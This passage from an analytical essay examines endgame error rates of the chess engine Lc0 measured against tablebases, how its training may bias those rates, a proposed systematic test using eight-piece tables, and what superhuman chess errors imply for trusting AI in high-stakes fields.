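The record is less clear for T60, the run that produced Haque's networks. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* lists a version from August 2020, during T60, that allowed self-play games to use Syzygy tables. But the developers would not consider using the tables in training until they had added a way to end games by tablebase result. T60's games up to then probably did not end by tablebase result, although the server could have corrected their results afterwards. The correction program stayed in development for years, and ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* lists its move into Lc0's main code in version 0.31.

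Forum users disagreed about how well these methods worked. In *Leela endgame training*, a poster blamed the correction for networks that shuffled their pieces in easily won endgames and made progress only as the fifty-move limit approached. This explanation is plausible because the network got the same training signal for a slow win as for a fast one. Haque's test does not count such delays as mistakes, so the correction could lower the measured error rate without making Lc0 better at finishing games.

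Kappe (2018) tried training a network on perfect play from tablebases and concluded that it needed some imperfect games to see enough different positions. Another user in the thread complained that self-play had the opposite problem, with so many mistakes distorting the results that Lc0 treated every ending as won or lost. In April 2020, a poster in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play* (2020) argued that Lc0's poor endgame play had ended with the T40 run.

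Stopping training games early and correcting their results would bias the endgame error rates in opposite directions as estimates of middlegame errors. If few training games reached late endings, Lc0 would be less prepared for Haque's positions than for middlegames, and the rates would overstate its middlegame errors. If the results were corrected with tablebases, Lc0 trained on unusually accurate labels for positions close to those in the test. A corrected result is a less reliable label for a position many moves earlier, so the rates would understate Lc0's middlegame errors.

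It is unclear what T60 used, so nobody can say which bias was larger. Haque left counting the training positions for future work, but that count would at least show how much the network had trained on late endings. Any bias may also affect Stockfish, whose networks are now trained on Lc0's evaluations.

### Checking verdicts against newer tables

The most direct test would use a tablebase to check moves or evaluations that engines produced before it existed. The Lichess post gives examples of such checks on individual positions, mostly from games between human players.

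In a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could draw only by moving the bishop to h1. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this. The first computer tool able to resolve the position was FinalGen, a 2012 program that solves endings in which each side has exactly one piece besides its king and pawns. The eight-piece tablebases confirmed the answer.

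In another case, the tables contradicted a rule of thumb. Players normally expect a draw in endings like the one Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky reached in 2000, because Black's bishop controls the important corner square, but White could have won this one. Lichess chose these isolated examples to illustrate the tables, so they give no error rate for engines.

The same tables would allow a systematic test, because every legal move from a position in the set leads to another solved position. A researcher could run it in four steps:

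1. Run an engine without tablebases on positions from real games with five, six and seven pieces, using only positions with an opposing pair of pawns, as in the eight-piece set.
2. Use the trend in its error rate to predict the rate with eight pieces.
3. Run the engine on eight-piece positions from real games, with the same search budgets, and compare the result with the prediction.
4. Repeat the test on randomly generated positions.

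Requiring an opposing pair of pawns throughout would keep the pawn structures comparable as the number of pieces grows. The last step would show how much the error rate depends on using positions from games. These positions could come from the CCRL database of engine games, which Lichess has already scanned for eight-piece endings.

The sample would have to be large, because at the KQRkq error rate of 0.028%, ten thousand multi-outcome positions would produce only about three mistakes, while a million would produce about 280. Testing a million positions would take about two weeks at the speed of Haque's KQkq test. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat the fifty-move rule, because the eight-piece tables store the distance to the next capture or promotion and do not always show whether the rule would turn a win into a draw.

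This test would take less work with recorded games, since it could use the moves that engines played in eight-piece endings before the tables came out. But many of those engines could consult smaller tablebases during their search, so the results would reflect play with that help.

Lichess reports that its collaborators have also solved some nine-piece endings with two pairs of opposing pawns, which would extend the test by one more piece. Nine pieces is still far fewer than in a typical middlegame, but if the predictions failed at eight or nine pieces, there would be little reason to trust them at 20.

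### Trust in other superhuman systems

Müller, who presented the talk for Haque and colleagues, ends by asking whether fields that need strong guarantees of correctness, such as medicine and safety-critical engineering, can learn from their results. Haque's thesis gives the example of drug design, where a small deviation from the exact answer could have serious consequences.

Fluri and colleagues go further, arguing that a single inconsistency shows that nobody should rely on a model to be correct every time. They call such flaws a major barrier to trusting current models with critical decisions.

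The chess evidence supports the point that superhuman strength does not guarantee error-free play. Lc0 is far stronger than any human, yet it made mistakes with only four pieces on the board. KataGo also made errors in solved Go endgames, so the problem is not limited to chess.

Whether people should use such a system anyway is a separate question. Lc0 very rarely made mistakes in four-piece endings once it could search, and human doctors and engineers cannot guarantee perfect decisions either. A fair comparison would measure the system against whoever would otherwise make the decision and account for the harm each error does. Chess provides little evidence about harm, because a mistake can lose at most one game.

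The error rates do not carry over to other fields. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole position, and Lc0 trained on millions of complete games. Fluri and colleagues also tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that their forecasts were very inconsistent. In one legal test, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. But neither model was known to be superhuman at these tasks, so their failures show little about how often a superhuman system would fail.

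Chess engines can also look up the exact answer once few enough pieces remain. This remedy is rarely available elsewhere, and a doctor using an AI system, for example, usually has no table of exact answers to consult.
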